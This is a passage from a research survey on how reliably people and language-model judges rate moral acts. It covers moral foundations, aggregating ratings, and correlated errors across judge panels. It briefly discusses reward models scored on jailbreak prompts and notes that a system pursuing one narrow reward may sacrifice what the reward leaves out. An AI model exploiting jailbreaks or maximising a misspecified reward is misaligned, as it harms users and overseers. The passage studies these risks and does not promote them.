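| Purity violations | 4.14 | 5.70 |

The 4.14 in the bottom row is weak support for the harm account, because harm violations also had an average impurity rating of 4.19, and few people would conclude that impurity explains why we condemn violence. Participants may have given acts they disliked poor marks on every question. Ratings of the two kinds of act still differed clearly in the expected directions, so people can tell harm from impurity.

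*The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning* offers indirect evidence against harm as the single mechanism. The effect of absolute language on people's support for care and fairness depended on their scores on a measure of rule-based moral reasoning, which mostly concerns harm. Its effect on support for the other foundations did not. If harm were behind all five foundations, the scores should have made a difference for all of them. But failing to find an effect is weak evidence, especially when the effect is an interaction between two influences.

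Critics also object to how the theory defines a moral wrong. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* argues that requiring an intentional agent and a suffering victim is too rigid, because research on categories shows that people classify things differently in different contexts. The theory also becomes hard to test if any condemned act counts as harmful once somebody perceives harm in it. Its defenders need to measure or change perceived harm separately from condemnation, as researchers tried to do in the health experiments.

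*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the human evidence as supporting a position between one dimension and several, because researchers often find several correlated dimensions.

Language models may organise moral content in a similar way. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier for each of six moral foundations on the internal activity of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each classifier picks out a direction in that activity. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average over all pairs was 0.26, so the directions overlapped but remained distinct. The classifiers identify the kind of moral issue a text raises but do not measure how wrong an act is, so a model judge could distinguish betrayal from cruelty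 and still score both on a single scale of badness.

### Two wrongs in one case

A case often contains more than one wrong. The nurse might read the file and then lie about it. If moral ratings added up like weights, researchers could predict the rating of the whole case from the ratings of the separate wrongs.

In *Morality Judgments* (1972), Michael Birnbaum tested this with 16 acts, from keeping a dime found in a telephone booth to poisoning a neighbour's dog because it barked. First, 81 students rated the acts one at a time. Then 100 other students rated 25 pairs of acts, judging how wrong it would be to do both, and another 38 rated 64 pairs. Birnbaum reversed the nine-point scale for his analysis, so lower numbers mean worse acts.

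A weighted average of the two acts' separate ratings predicted the ratings of pairs very well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95, but the errors followed a pattern. Replacing one act with a worse one lowered the pair's rating more when the other act was mild. This was true of 85 of the 100 students in the first experiment. If people simply added or averaged, the drop would be the same whatever the other act was.

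The gap between the two acts also mattered. Keeping the dime (8.79) and poisoning the dog (1.95) have an average of 5.37. Pocketing a tip left for a waitress (4.85) and getting your own way by playing on people's sympathies (5.78) have an average of 5.32. An averaging model with equal weights predicts almost the same rating for both pairs. Birnbaum found that people judge pairs with a wide gap more harshly than an average predicts, as if the worse act pulled the rating towards itself. His model, in simplified form, is

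rating of the pair = average − c × (gap between the acts ÷ average)

where c is a positive constant estimated from the data. Adding the second term removed more than half of the error that the averaging model left.

The rating scale could have created this pattern, as it did when students rated exam results in weak and strong classes. Birnbaum therefore removed the pairs that contained either of the two worst acts, relabelled the scale to leave more room for serious wrongs, and stretched the ratings mathematically. The pattern remained each time. He couldn't firmly establish its cause, because a model that gives worse acts more weight makes similar predictions.

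Good acts don't fully cancel equal bad ones either. Johnson and Ahn's *Principles of moral accounting* reports nine studies of how people judge someone who does both. Someone who litters and then picks up the same amount of rubbish has done no net damage, but people still blame them, though less than someone who only litters. Picking up twice as much hardly reduces the blame further. A good deed also earns more credit if it comes after the harm and repairs something similar. Johnson and Ahn think people are mainly judging character, which would explain why they don't simply subtract the benefit from the damage.

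These results are a problem for a benchmark that rates each step of a chatbot's behaviour and averages the scores. The average may still be good when one serious betrayal occurs among many harmless steps, but a person judging the whole episode would probably give the betrayal more weight.

### Agreement differs between dimensions

If moral judgement has several dimensions, raters may be reliable on some and unreliable on others. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) had five language models score 847 Reddit dilemmas and 1,048 Chinese ones on six moral foundations, from −2 to +2. The scores describe how strongly each concern features in the story, not how wrong anyone's conduct was. Two of the researchers also scored 40 texts (20 stories, each in English and Chinese) without seeing the models' scores. The sample deliberately included many difficult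 cases.

| Foundation | Alpha, five models | Weighted kappa, two people | Weighted kappa, people's mean and models' median | People and models within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 78% |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 85% |
| Proportionality | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Loyalty | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 93% |
| Purity | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 88% |

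Agreement among the models exceeded 0.667, the lower limit in Krippendorff's rule of thumb, only for care/harm. The same three foundations had the highest agreement among the models and between the two people. Li, Kang and De Bie conclude that some foundations are harder for anyone to annotate consistently.

The difficulty may arise partly because a single moral foundation covers different things. The Reddit dilemmas mostly involved authority within families, while the Chinese ones mostly involved authority within institutions. When the researchers split authority into these two kinds, they could predict the models' verdicts slightly better.

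But the last column suggests another reason for some of the low coefficients. The people and the models were within one point most often on equality and least often on care/harm, although care/harm had the highest kappa. Kappa can be low despite close agreement if a concern seldom features strongly in the stories, as with the rare mentions of purity in the Reddit comments. To find out whether raters struggle with equality or purity, researchers would need cases in which those concerns vary as much as harm does.

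## What is lost when several moral dimensions become one number?

Moral judgements involve several concerns, such as harm, honesty and loyalty, so a rater who gives an act a single score has to combine them. Combining them always loses some information, but the score may still be good enough. For example, to choose the least bad of three options, we only need a score that puts them in the right order.

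### When numbers can represent a ranking

We can represent a ranking of a finite list of acts with numbers, by numbering the acts in order, if the ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two acts, either one is worse or they are equally bad. It is transitive if, whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is also worse than C.

If acts can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, those two conditions no longer guarantee a matching score. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that, under mild technical assumptions, such a score always exists if the ranking is also continuous, meaning that a small enough change to two acts never reverses a clear verdict between them.

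Strict priorities make a moral ranking discontinuous. If someone judges acts by harm and considers dishonesty only to break ties, then the more dishonest of two acts with a harm of 5 is worse. But if the more honest act causes even a trillionth of a point more harm, it becomes the worse one. No single score can represent this ranking when harm varies continuously. Each level of harm would need its own stretch of the number line for the different degrees of dishonesty, and these stretches couldn't overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch contains, but there are more levels of harm than fractions.

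On an ordinary rating scale, a single number can give one moral dimension strict priority over another. If harm and dishonesty are both rated in whole numbers from 0 to 10, the score 11 × harm + dishonesty gives harm strict priority, because one more point of harm adds 11 and dishonesty can add at most 10. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a looser version to train search agents, which look up information to answer questions. It scores the answer and the usefulness of the search from 0 to 1, then adds a quarter of the search score to the answer score. A fully correct answer therefore always gets a higher total than a completely wrong one. But an answer that scores 0.5 after a perfect search gets 0.75 in total, which is higher than the 0.6 for a better answer after a useless search.

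Uncertainty makes strict priorities harder to keep. Developers usually weight the score of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out what this requires, building on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under its continuity condition, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify any risk of torture will reject this. The formula above can't represent their view either, because a 1% risk of the maximum harm adds only 1.1 to the score, less than two points of dishonesty would add.

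The theorem also requires independence, which means that mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues show that a fixed limit can violate this condition. Suppose a hospital allows an expected privacy breach rate of at most 1%. Procedure A saves 5 lives a year and breaches the privacy of 0.5% of patients, while procedure B saves 8 lives and breaches the privacy of 1.5%. The hospital has to choose A. Now suppose that a coin toss will first decide whether to use a third procedure instead, which saves 2 lives and causes no breaches. The expected breach rate with B falls to 0.75%, which is within the limit, so B is now better than A because it saves more lives.

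Scoring each step of an agent's behaviour separately and adding up the scores requires a fifth condition, which is roughly that earlier events can change how much a later event matters but not whether it is good or bad. A confession violates this condition because it is good after a crime but bad if the person did nothing. A developer can avoid this problem by showing the judge the relevant history at each step.

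### Values that resist ranking

Some philosophers reject completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. So the careers don't seem equal either.

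Suppose a rater can't say whether breaking a promise to a friend is worse than lying to a colleague, and gives both a 6. A slightly more serious lie should then get a 6.1, which rates it worse than the broken promise. If the rater doesn't believe that, no pair of numbers expresses their view.

Defenders of complete rankings reply that the two options may have a definite order that we don't know. Others say that "worse" is vague, like "bald", so there may be no fact about whether it applies in a close case. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

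These accounts disagree about why the comparison is difficult, but they all imply that a rater who gives both acts a 6 seems more certain than they are. Overlapping ranges, such as 5–7 for each act, would at least record the difficulty.

### The same score for different reasons

A score can preserve a ranking perfectly and still lose the reasons for it. If one chatbot answer gets a 3 out of 10 because it was cruel and another gets a 3 because it was false, the developers need to fix different things, but they can't tell that from the scores.

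Agreement on verdicts can hide the same kind of difference. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) collected new verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 cases from the ETHICS dataset. The models often agreed closely with the majority verdict. But even when their verdicts matched, people and models differed in how much they emphasised considerations such as harm, respect, promises and what people deserve. People and models may both give reasons that didn't produce their verdicts, so the study is better evidence about how they justify judgements than about how they make them.

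### What a midpoint hides

A doctor lies to spare a dying patient distress. One rater gives this a 0 on a scale from −4 to +4 because they see strong reasons on both sides. The rater also gives a 0 to wearing odd socks because nothing is at stake. Psychologists call the first attitude ambivalence and the second indifference.

Experiments outside ethics show that people use the midpoint of a scale for both neutrality and ambivalence. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, asked 45 people for their views of robots and staplers. The ratings were equivalent on a scale from negative to positive, but people reported much more ambivalence about robots. In a pilot study with 39 other people, the ratings averaged 4.03 for robots and 4.10 for staplers on a seven-point scale. In an earlier experiment that Stapels and Eyssel describe, 29 pictures that people had all rated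 as neutral varied widely in how much conflict they caused.

Asking separately how positive and how negative someone feels distinguishes the two attitudes. A common index of ambivalence is

ambivalence = (positive + negative) ÷ 2 − the gap between them

Someone who answers 1 and 1 has an ambivalence score of 1, and someone who answers 6 and 6 scores 6. Someone who answers 6 and 2 scores 0 because their view is mostly one-sided. A single scale can't record the information in these separate answers. In a survey of 1,146 people about robots, also described by Stapels and Eyssel, positive and negative attitudes had a correlation of 0.21. The correlation would have been close to −1 if the two were opposite ends of one scale.

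*Beyond the bipolar*, a paper on customer satisfaction, adds that some people who choose the midpoint say they had mixed feelings. For a model judge, the difference between mixed and neutral cases affects which ones need human attention. A developer who sends only the lowest-scoring answers to reviewers would let through both the doctor's lie and the odd socks.

### Compromises that fixed weights never choose

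The simplest way to combine several scores is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add them up. This method rules out some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights are.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it thinks of their bad novel. The table shows three possible answers, each scored from 0 to 10 for honesty and for kindness.

| Answer | Honesty | Kindness | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
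|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Flattering | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Tactful | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Many people would prefer the tactful answer, and neither of the other answers beats it on both qualities. But if the weights add up to 1, its total is always 4, while the better of the other two always gets at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the tactful answer win. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums have this limitation whenever the set of best available trade-offs curves inwards, as it does here.

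The fixed weights cause the problem, not the use of a single number. If we multiply honesty by kindness instead, the tactful answer gets 16 and the others get 0. The tactful answer also ranks first if we take the lower of each answer's two scores. Birnbaum found that people's judgements of two wrongs together depart from a simple average, so there is no strong reason to make a judge use one.

Averaging across answers suits quantities that add up over time, such as fuel and travel time, much better than it suits honesty and kindness. If the chatbot alternated between blunt and flattering answers, it would average 5 for honesty and 5 for kindness, which a defender of weighted sums could call better than 4 and 4. But half the novelists would receive a cruel answer and the other half a false one.

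### Averaging people who weigh things differently

Averaging people's scores can hide a conflict between the raters, even if each person combines their concerns sensibly. Suppose 60% of raters give harm a weight of 0.9 and dishonesty a weight of 0.1, and the other 40% do the reverse. They all rate three acts, giving higher numbers to worse acts.

| Act | Harm, dishonesty | Score from the 60% | Score from the 40% | Average |
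|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel truth | 8, 0 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 4.64 |
| Harmful lie | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.50 |
| Mild lie | 1, 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.84 |

The cruel truth and the harmful lie have almost the same average rating, although everyone agrees on the lie and the two groups differ by 6.4 points on the cruel truth. The averages reflect weights of 0.58 for harm and 0.42 for dishonesty, but nobody uses those weights. A filter that blocks everything with an average above 5 would allow the cruel truth, even though 60% of people rate it well above 5.

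The distribution of ratings would show the conflict that a single number hides, but models may reproduce that distribution badly. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues collected 1,618 real dilemmas with the range of human verdicts on each. Models matched human judgements only where people largely agreed.

Reward models trained on choices combine people's judgments differently. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to pooled choices from people with different values. They proved that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An act's Borda count for wrongness is the share of people who judge it worse than another act, averaged over all the other acts in the set.

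This makes the result depend on which other acts are in the data. If raters compare only the cruel truth and the harmful lie, 60% judge the cruel truth worse, so it ranks as worse. If they also compare both with the mild lie, 60% judge the cruel truth worse than each of the other acts, so its Borda count is 60%. The harmful lie is judged worse than the cruel truth by 40% and worse than the mild lie by everyone, so its count is 70%. The harmful lie now ranks as worse than the cruel truth, although nobody has changed their mind.

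Choices also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American scholarship for students from low-income families. If 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about it and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 points. But a chatbot trained on the users' pooled choices would leave the grant out.

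Numerical ratings would preserve the minority's larger stakes if everyone used the scale the same way. They would also give more influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. The two methods rank the options in the same order when the differences between raters follow the same pattern for every option. When people disagree about some acts and agree about others, as in the table, no method can always recover the average from choices alone.

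### Wrong concerns or wrong strength?

When a judge's score differs from people's, the judge may be responding to the wrong concerns, or to the right ones too strongly or too weakly. Chun (2026) tries to separate these errors in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, an ICML workshop paper with 522,292 observations across 40 model judges and 50 groups targeted by comments. The judges rated comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus from −5 (strongly harmful) to +5 (strongly supportive), so the results are about hate speech, not the morality of acts.

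For each target group, Chun estimated how strongly each of six moral concerns predicted people's ratings, and did the same for each judge. This gives two sets of six weights to compare:

orientation fit = (1 + cosine of the angle between the two sets) ÷ 2

calibration error = √(average squared difference between the weights)

Suppose people weigh only two concerns, with weights of 0.6 for care and 0.2 for purity. A judge with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 has a perfect orientation fit of 1 and a calibration error of 0.22. Its weights are in the same proportion as people's but half as large, so a developer could rescale its scores. A judge with weights of 0.2 and 0.6 has an orientation fit of 0.8 and a calibration error of 0.40. Rescaling wouldn't help, because this judge gives more weight to purity than to care, while people do the opposite.

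Judges' ratings were closest to people's when their orientation fit was high and their calibration error was low. Chun also concludes that the two measures are tightly linked in people but more separable in models, because calibration error fell by 1.32 for each unit of orientation fit in people and by only 0.27 in models. The difference in slopes is weak evidence for this, because the models' results lay closer to their line (an R² of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for people) and the calibration measure itself depends on direction. The purity-minded judge above has the larger calibration error even though its weights are as strong overall as people's. With larger or noisier weights, the same difference in direction produces a larger error, which could explain the steeper line for people.

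Chun found that of 13 judges that looked well aligned on a typical target group, 12 had poor orientation on at least one of 50 groups despite a low calibration error. Chance could explain this result, given the number of groups checked. If each group had an independent 5% chance of showing this pattern by accident, 92% of judges would have at least one such group, the same proportion Chun found. The advice to check judges separately on each kind of content is still sensible, since an average could hide a real failure.

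An error in the strength of a rating can also look like a cultural preference. *Jury Duty* (2026) compared six model judges that can process images with raters from the United States and China, though not on moral acceptability. The judges' scores were closer to the Chinese raters', which the paper attributes to a "positivity floor" in the scores. Giving the judges examples of human ratings increased this lean toward the Chinese raters.

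### Is one reward enough?

AI researchers have argued about single scores more generally. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising one reward in a rich environment could produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, needs to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals. The paper says a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as attitudes to risk.

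The program AlphaZero learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier programmers had struggled to combine separate skills, such as openings and tactics. AlphaZero learned to balance them because they all served the same goal. However, people don't agree on how to weigh honesty against kindness the way they agree on who has won a game of Go.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that intelligent behaviour often serves several conflicting goals. Besides pointing to the limits of weighted sums, they argue that a system that keeps its goals separate can adapt quickly when priorities change. Separate goals also make it possible to identify which trade-off led to a bad decision, while a single reward shows only that the chosen action scored highest. They also worry about safety, because a system that pursues a single simple reward without limit may sacrifice everything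 the reward leaves out.

A finite rating scale can represent strict priorities, although Vamplew and colleagues say that no single number can. A single formula can also include hunger as an input, though they argue that animals can't have one fixed exchange rate between their goals because the value of food depends on hunger. Their practical argument is better: a suitable reward may exist without anyone knowing how to write it down, and people may find it easier to specify several goals than one formula that balances them all.

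The two papers are also partly about different questions. Silver and colleagues make a claim about which abilities could emerge, and they distinguish it from the claim that rewards can represent every goal. Vamplew and colleagues accept that one reward may be enough for some abilities, including knowledge and imitation. A system could be highly capable and still have a reward that gives honesty the wrong weight.

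### When to combine the scores

Defenders of a single score can say that every decision eventually requires ranking the options. A chatbot can send only one answer, and a filter has to block a comment or allow it. On this view, separate scores for harm and honesty only postpone weighing one against the other.

But waiting to combine the dimensions into one number can preserve information that the decision needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with reward models that estimate a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. In their training data, people had judged half of the pairs of answers for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness, but the data didn't label which criteria applied to each pair. They measured how often the models rated a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety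 training.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched people's choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ordinary use | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious use | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the researchers ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each distribution, so a very helpful answer ranked low if it might also be harmful. This roughly halved the preference for harmful answers compared with a single score, but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. The improvement came from the cautious ranking rule and not from estimating a distribution, since the same model did worse than a single score when the researchers used it in the ordinary way. The researchers tested only which answers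 the reward models preferred and did not train a chatbot on them.

The cautious rule is itself a moral choice. It gives heavy weight to any standard an answer might fail, which suits dangerous requests but could make a chatbot too timid about harmless ones. Developers who have a distribution can adjust the rule for different uses without collecting new ratings, but if they have only one score, they have already made that choice for every use, perhaps without noticing.

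Vamplew and colleagues go further and propose training a system on several goals at once, then letting a person choose the balance between them. After a bad outcome, the person could change that balance, often without retraining the system. They also point out that a system doesn't have to settle every conflict itself. If a parrot flies into an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against lost production, the system could stop the machines and ask someone.

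Keeping scores separate also has drawbacks. Raters have to answer more questions and may agree poorly on some of them, as the models in Li, Kang and De Bie's study did on purity. A developer who later combines such scores, with a large weight on purity, could get a less reliable result than one overall rating would have given.

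## Which changes to the procedure make ratings more reliable?

A single number always loses some moral detail, but researchers can reduce the error in it. How they do this depends on the kind of error.

| Source of error | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A rater's answers vary by chance | Average repeated ratings |
| A small group of raters may not represent the population | Recruit more people from it |
| Some raters are generally harsher than others | Correct for severity, using cases that many raters share |
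| Raters interpret the question differently | Give clearer criteria or reference examples |
| Raters make the same mistakes | Add raters of a different kind, and check a sample against trusted ratings |

Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't help with the last problem, which is especially common among model judges.

### Why nine judges can be worth less than two

Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

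variance of the average error = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k

Independent judges would have a variance of σ² ÷ k. A panel with correlated errors is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.6 independent judges (9 ÷ 5.8). If each judge is typically off by 1 point, the average of the nine is typically off by 0.80 points, compared with 0.33 if their errors were independent. Even the average of an unlimited number of such judges would typically be off by 0.77 points.

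Several researchers have measured these correlations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had recent models choose the better of two answers, including pairs from a safety dataset. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shops.

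| Panel | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | General answer quality | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| The same three | Safety dataset | 0.60 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Ten judges built from five small open-weight models | General answer quality | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Nine judges from seven model families | Whether a sentence follows | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
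| 21 combinations of model and prompt | Product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 of 21 |

None of these tasks is a moral rating, but we can roughly estimate how correlated models' errors are on moral questions from the 500 ethical cases in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. Machidon and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on about 89% of cases, but agreed with one another on 91%. If their errors were independent, two of these models would have agreed on only about 80%. Each question had two possible answers, so the figures imply that a pair of models both differed from the human majority on about 7% of cases, compared with 1.3% if their errors were independent, which gives an error correlation of about 0.56.

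This estimate is probably too high. Only three people judged each case, so their majority will sometimes differ from what most people would say. Models that give the more common answer then appear to make the same mistake.

Kohli's nine model judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped, and five judges provided 90% of the panel's independent information.

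Choosing models from different companies has limited benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong and weak models. On the safety data, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 2.0 to 3.1 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%. On general answer quality, the mixed panel's errors were more independent than those of the three leading models in the first row of the table, but the panel was less accurate.

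People may add more independent information than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on these tasks. But the comparison favours people, because the right answer was defined as the one most people gave, so most people could never be wrong together, as all the models could.

### Showing the judge a scored example

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested several cheap changes on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of general answer quality that includes some safety questions. The judge scored four answers to each question from 1 to 10, and was correct if it scored the best answer higher than the other three. One change added a scored reference example to the prompt. Another added a sentence about what mattered for that type of question, such as whether the steps of a mathematical argument were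 valid.

| Prompt for GPT-5.4 | Correct with one score per answer | Correct with the average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a weak answer as the scored example | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With a one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

The example helped slightly when the judge scored each answer once, but made no real difference to the average of eight scores. The criterion helped in both cases. About 70% of the gain from averaging came from the first three scores.

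Part of that gain comes from the benchmark counting ties as wrong. With one score per answer, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie, compared with 4.5% after averaging eight scores. If every tie had been between the best answer and one other, and a coin toss had broken it, the standard prompt would have been right about 82% of the time with one score and 84% with eight. Averaging would then have gained about two points instead of ten.

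These results give little evidence on whether reference examples make a score of −3 mean the same thing to every judge, which is the main reason to use them in ethical ratings. If an example makes a judge one point harsher on all four answers, the same answer still wins. The judge model had also scored the examples itself, so the examples couldn't bring its scale closer to people's. A better test would use examples labeled with people's average ratings, like the benchmark acts given to human raters, and then measure how many points the judge's scores differ from people's.

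### Rewriting the guidelines

Written guidelines often leave raters to guess what separates a 2 from a 3. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to fill such gaps by reconstructing the reasoning behind existing human ratings. They asked a model to rate each item and explain its reasoning up to 16 times, and kept the first attempt that matched the human rating. They then had a model turn the reasoning that recurred across many items into step-by-step instructions and fuller descriptions of each score.

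Four models from different companies rated stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers using the original and the new guidelines. With the new guidelines, their average agreement with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361 on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Ignoring ties, the models put about 68% of pairs in the same order as people, up from 66%. The typical error, counting large errors more heavily, fell from 1.42 to 1.28 points. Agreement among the models also rose, from an ICC of 0.580 to 0.621, but this was the consistency form, which ignores whether some models rate more harshly than others.

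On the most subjective task, judging how engaging a story was, the models agreed less with one another (0.810, down from 0.883) but more with people (0.380, up from 0.303). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original guidelines had encouraged a bias that the models shared.

A matching rating doesn't prove that the model reconstructed a person's reasoning, but the guidelines can still be useful. A greater concern for moral ratings is that the researchers first removed items whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1 point, where several people's were available. This filter would probably exclude many moral scenarios, including divisive ones such as buying food for one's children before paying off debts.

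Clearer guidelines can also make models agree with one another without bringing them closer to people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the criteria on which five judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them without human ratings. On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change (a difference in Kendall's tau of −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the same number of other criteria had little effect on alpha. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the amount the researchers had set in advance.

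The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues used human ratings to select the reasoning, so the new guidelines contained some information about how people rate. Han and Kim's judges could learn only from their own disagreements. But the two studies also used different models and methods, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Many small questions instead of one score

*MoReBench* (2025) replaces an overall score with a checklist. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, in which a model either advises someone or has to act on its own. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for them, at least 20 for each dilemma, and another expert reviewed each list. Each criterion describes one thing that good reasoning should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A model judge decides only whether the reasoning meets each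 criterion. As the paper describes it, the score is

score = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) ÷ all the weights

with minus signs ignored. Suppose a model is asked what the nurse should do after reading her neighbour's file. The criteria might be to recognise that the neighbour didn't consent (+3), to consider whether the neighbour should be told (+2), and to suggest hiding what happened (−3). Reasoning that mentions consent, forgets about telling the neighbour and doesn't suggest a cover-up gets (3 + 3) ÷ 8, or 75%.

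When two experts checked the same answers against the criteria, their agreement (kappa) was 0.75. The best model judge, GPT-5, scored 77.5 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed criteria and false credit. The benchmark uses GPT-oss-120b as its judge, which scored 76.3 and cost about an eightieth as much.

A kappa of 0.75 is good for moral material, but it doesn't show that a checklist is more reliable than an overall score, because the experts didn't also give the answers overall scores. It also doesn't measure disagreement about the checklist itself, because both experts used the same one. Another philosopher might have chosen different criteria or weights. Researchers could measure this by asking two experts to write separate checklists for the same dilemmas and comparing the resulting scores.

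Checklists can introduce systematic errors. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, so *MoReBench* also reports length-corrected scores. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which scores the values that AI agents show in their actions, a model judge and three psychologists agreed exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 criteria. When they disagreed, it was most often because the model gave full credit for a criterion that the psychologists considered only partly met. Adding more criteria won't cancel an error that usually goes in the same direction. Different kinds of judge can also fail on the same criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

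A checklist also doesn't settle conflicts between criteria unless it specifies how to weigh them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that otherwise a judge may choose a trade-off without saying so and still agree with people. It recommends stating the trade-off in advance. When one answer was at least as good as the other on every criterion, choosing that answer went against people's choice only 0.9% of the time. For the additional pairs that a stated trade-off could decide, the disagreement rate was 3.9%.

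### Do detailed criteria just measure less?

Detailed criteria can raise agreement by replacing a difficult moral question with several easy ones. If we asked raters only whether the nurse had permission to open the file, they would agree almost perfectly, but their answers would leave out why she opened it and how the neighbour might feel.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives some support for this objection, using writing tasks. When three model judges each wrote their own criteria, the correlation between their scores was only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings, such as "Style" and "Creativity", restored 62% of the agreement they had with fully shared criteria, even though each judge still decided what the headings meant.

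*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, trained models to score well on criteria for moral reasoning. It reports that high-scoring answers were often more alike than one would expect on questions that seem to allow many reasonable views. The criteria may have been too narrow, or good reasoning about these questions may have a lot in common.

Defenders of detailed criteria can reply that making a question vague doesn't necessarily make it broader. If one rater interprets "wrong" as "harmful" and another as "forbidden", we learn little about the act from their disagreement. Criteria can also leave room for different conclusions. *MoReBench* tested this by having experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.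 With so few dilemmas, the experiment can't rule out a bias of up to about 0.09 towards one set, but it does show that the criteria don't heavily penalise either side.

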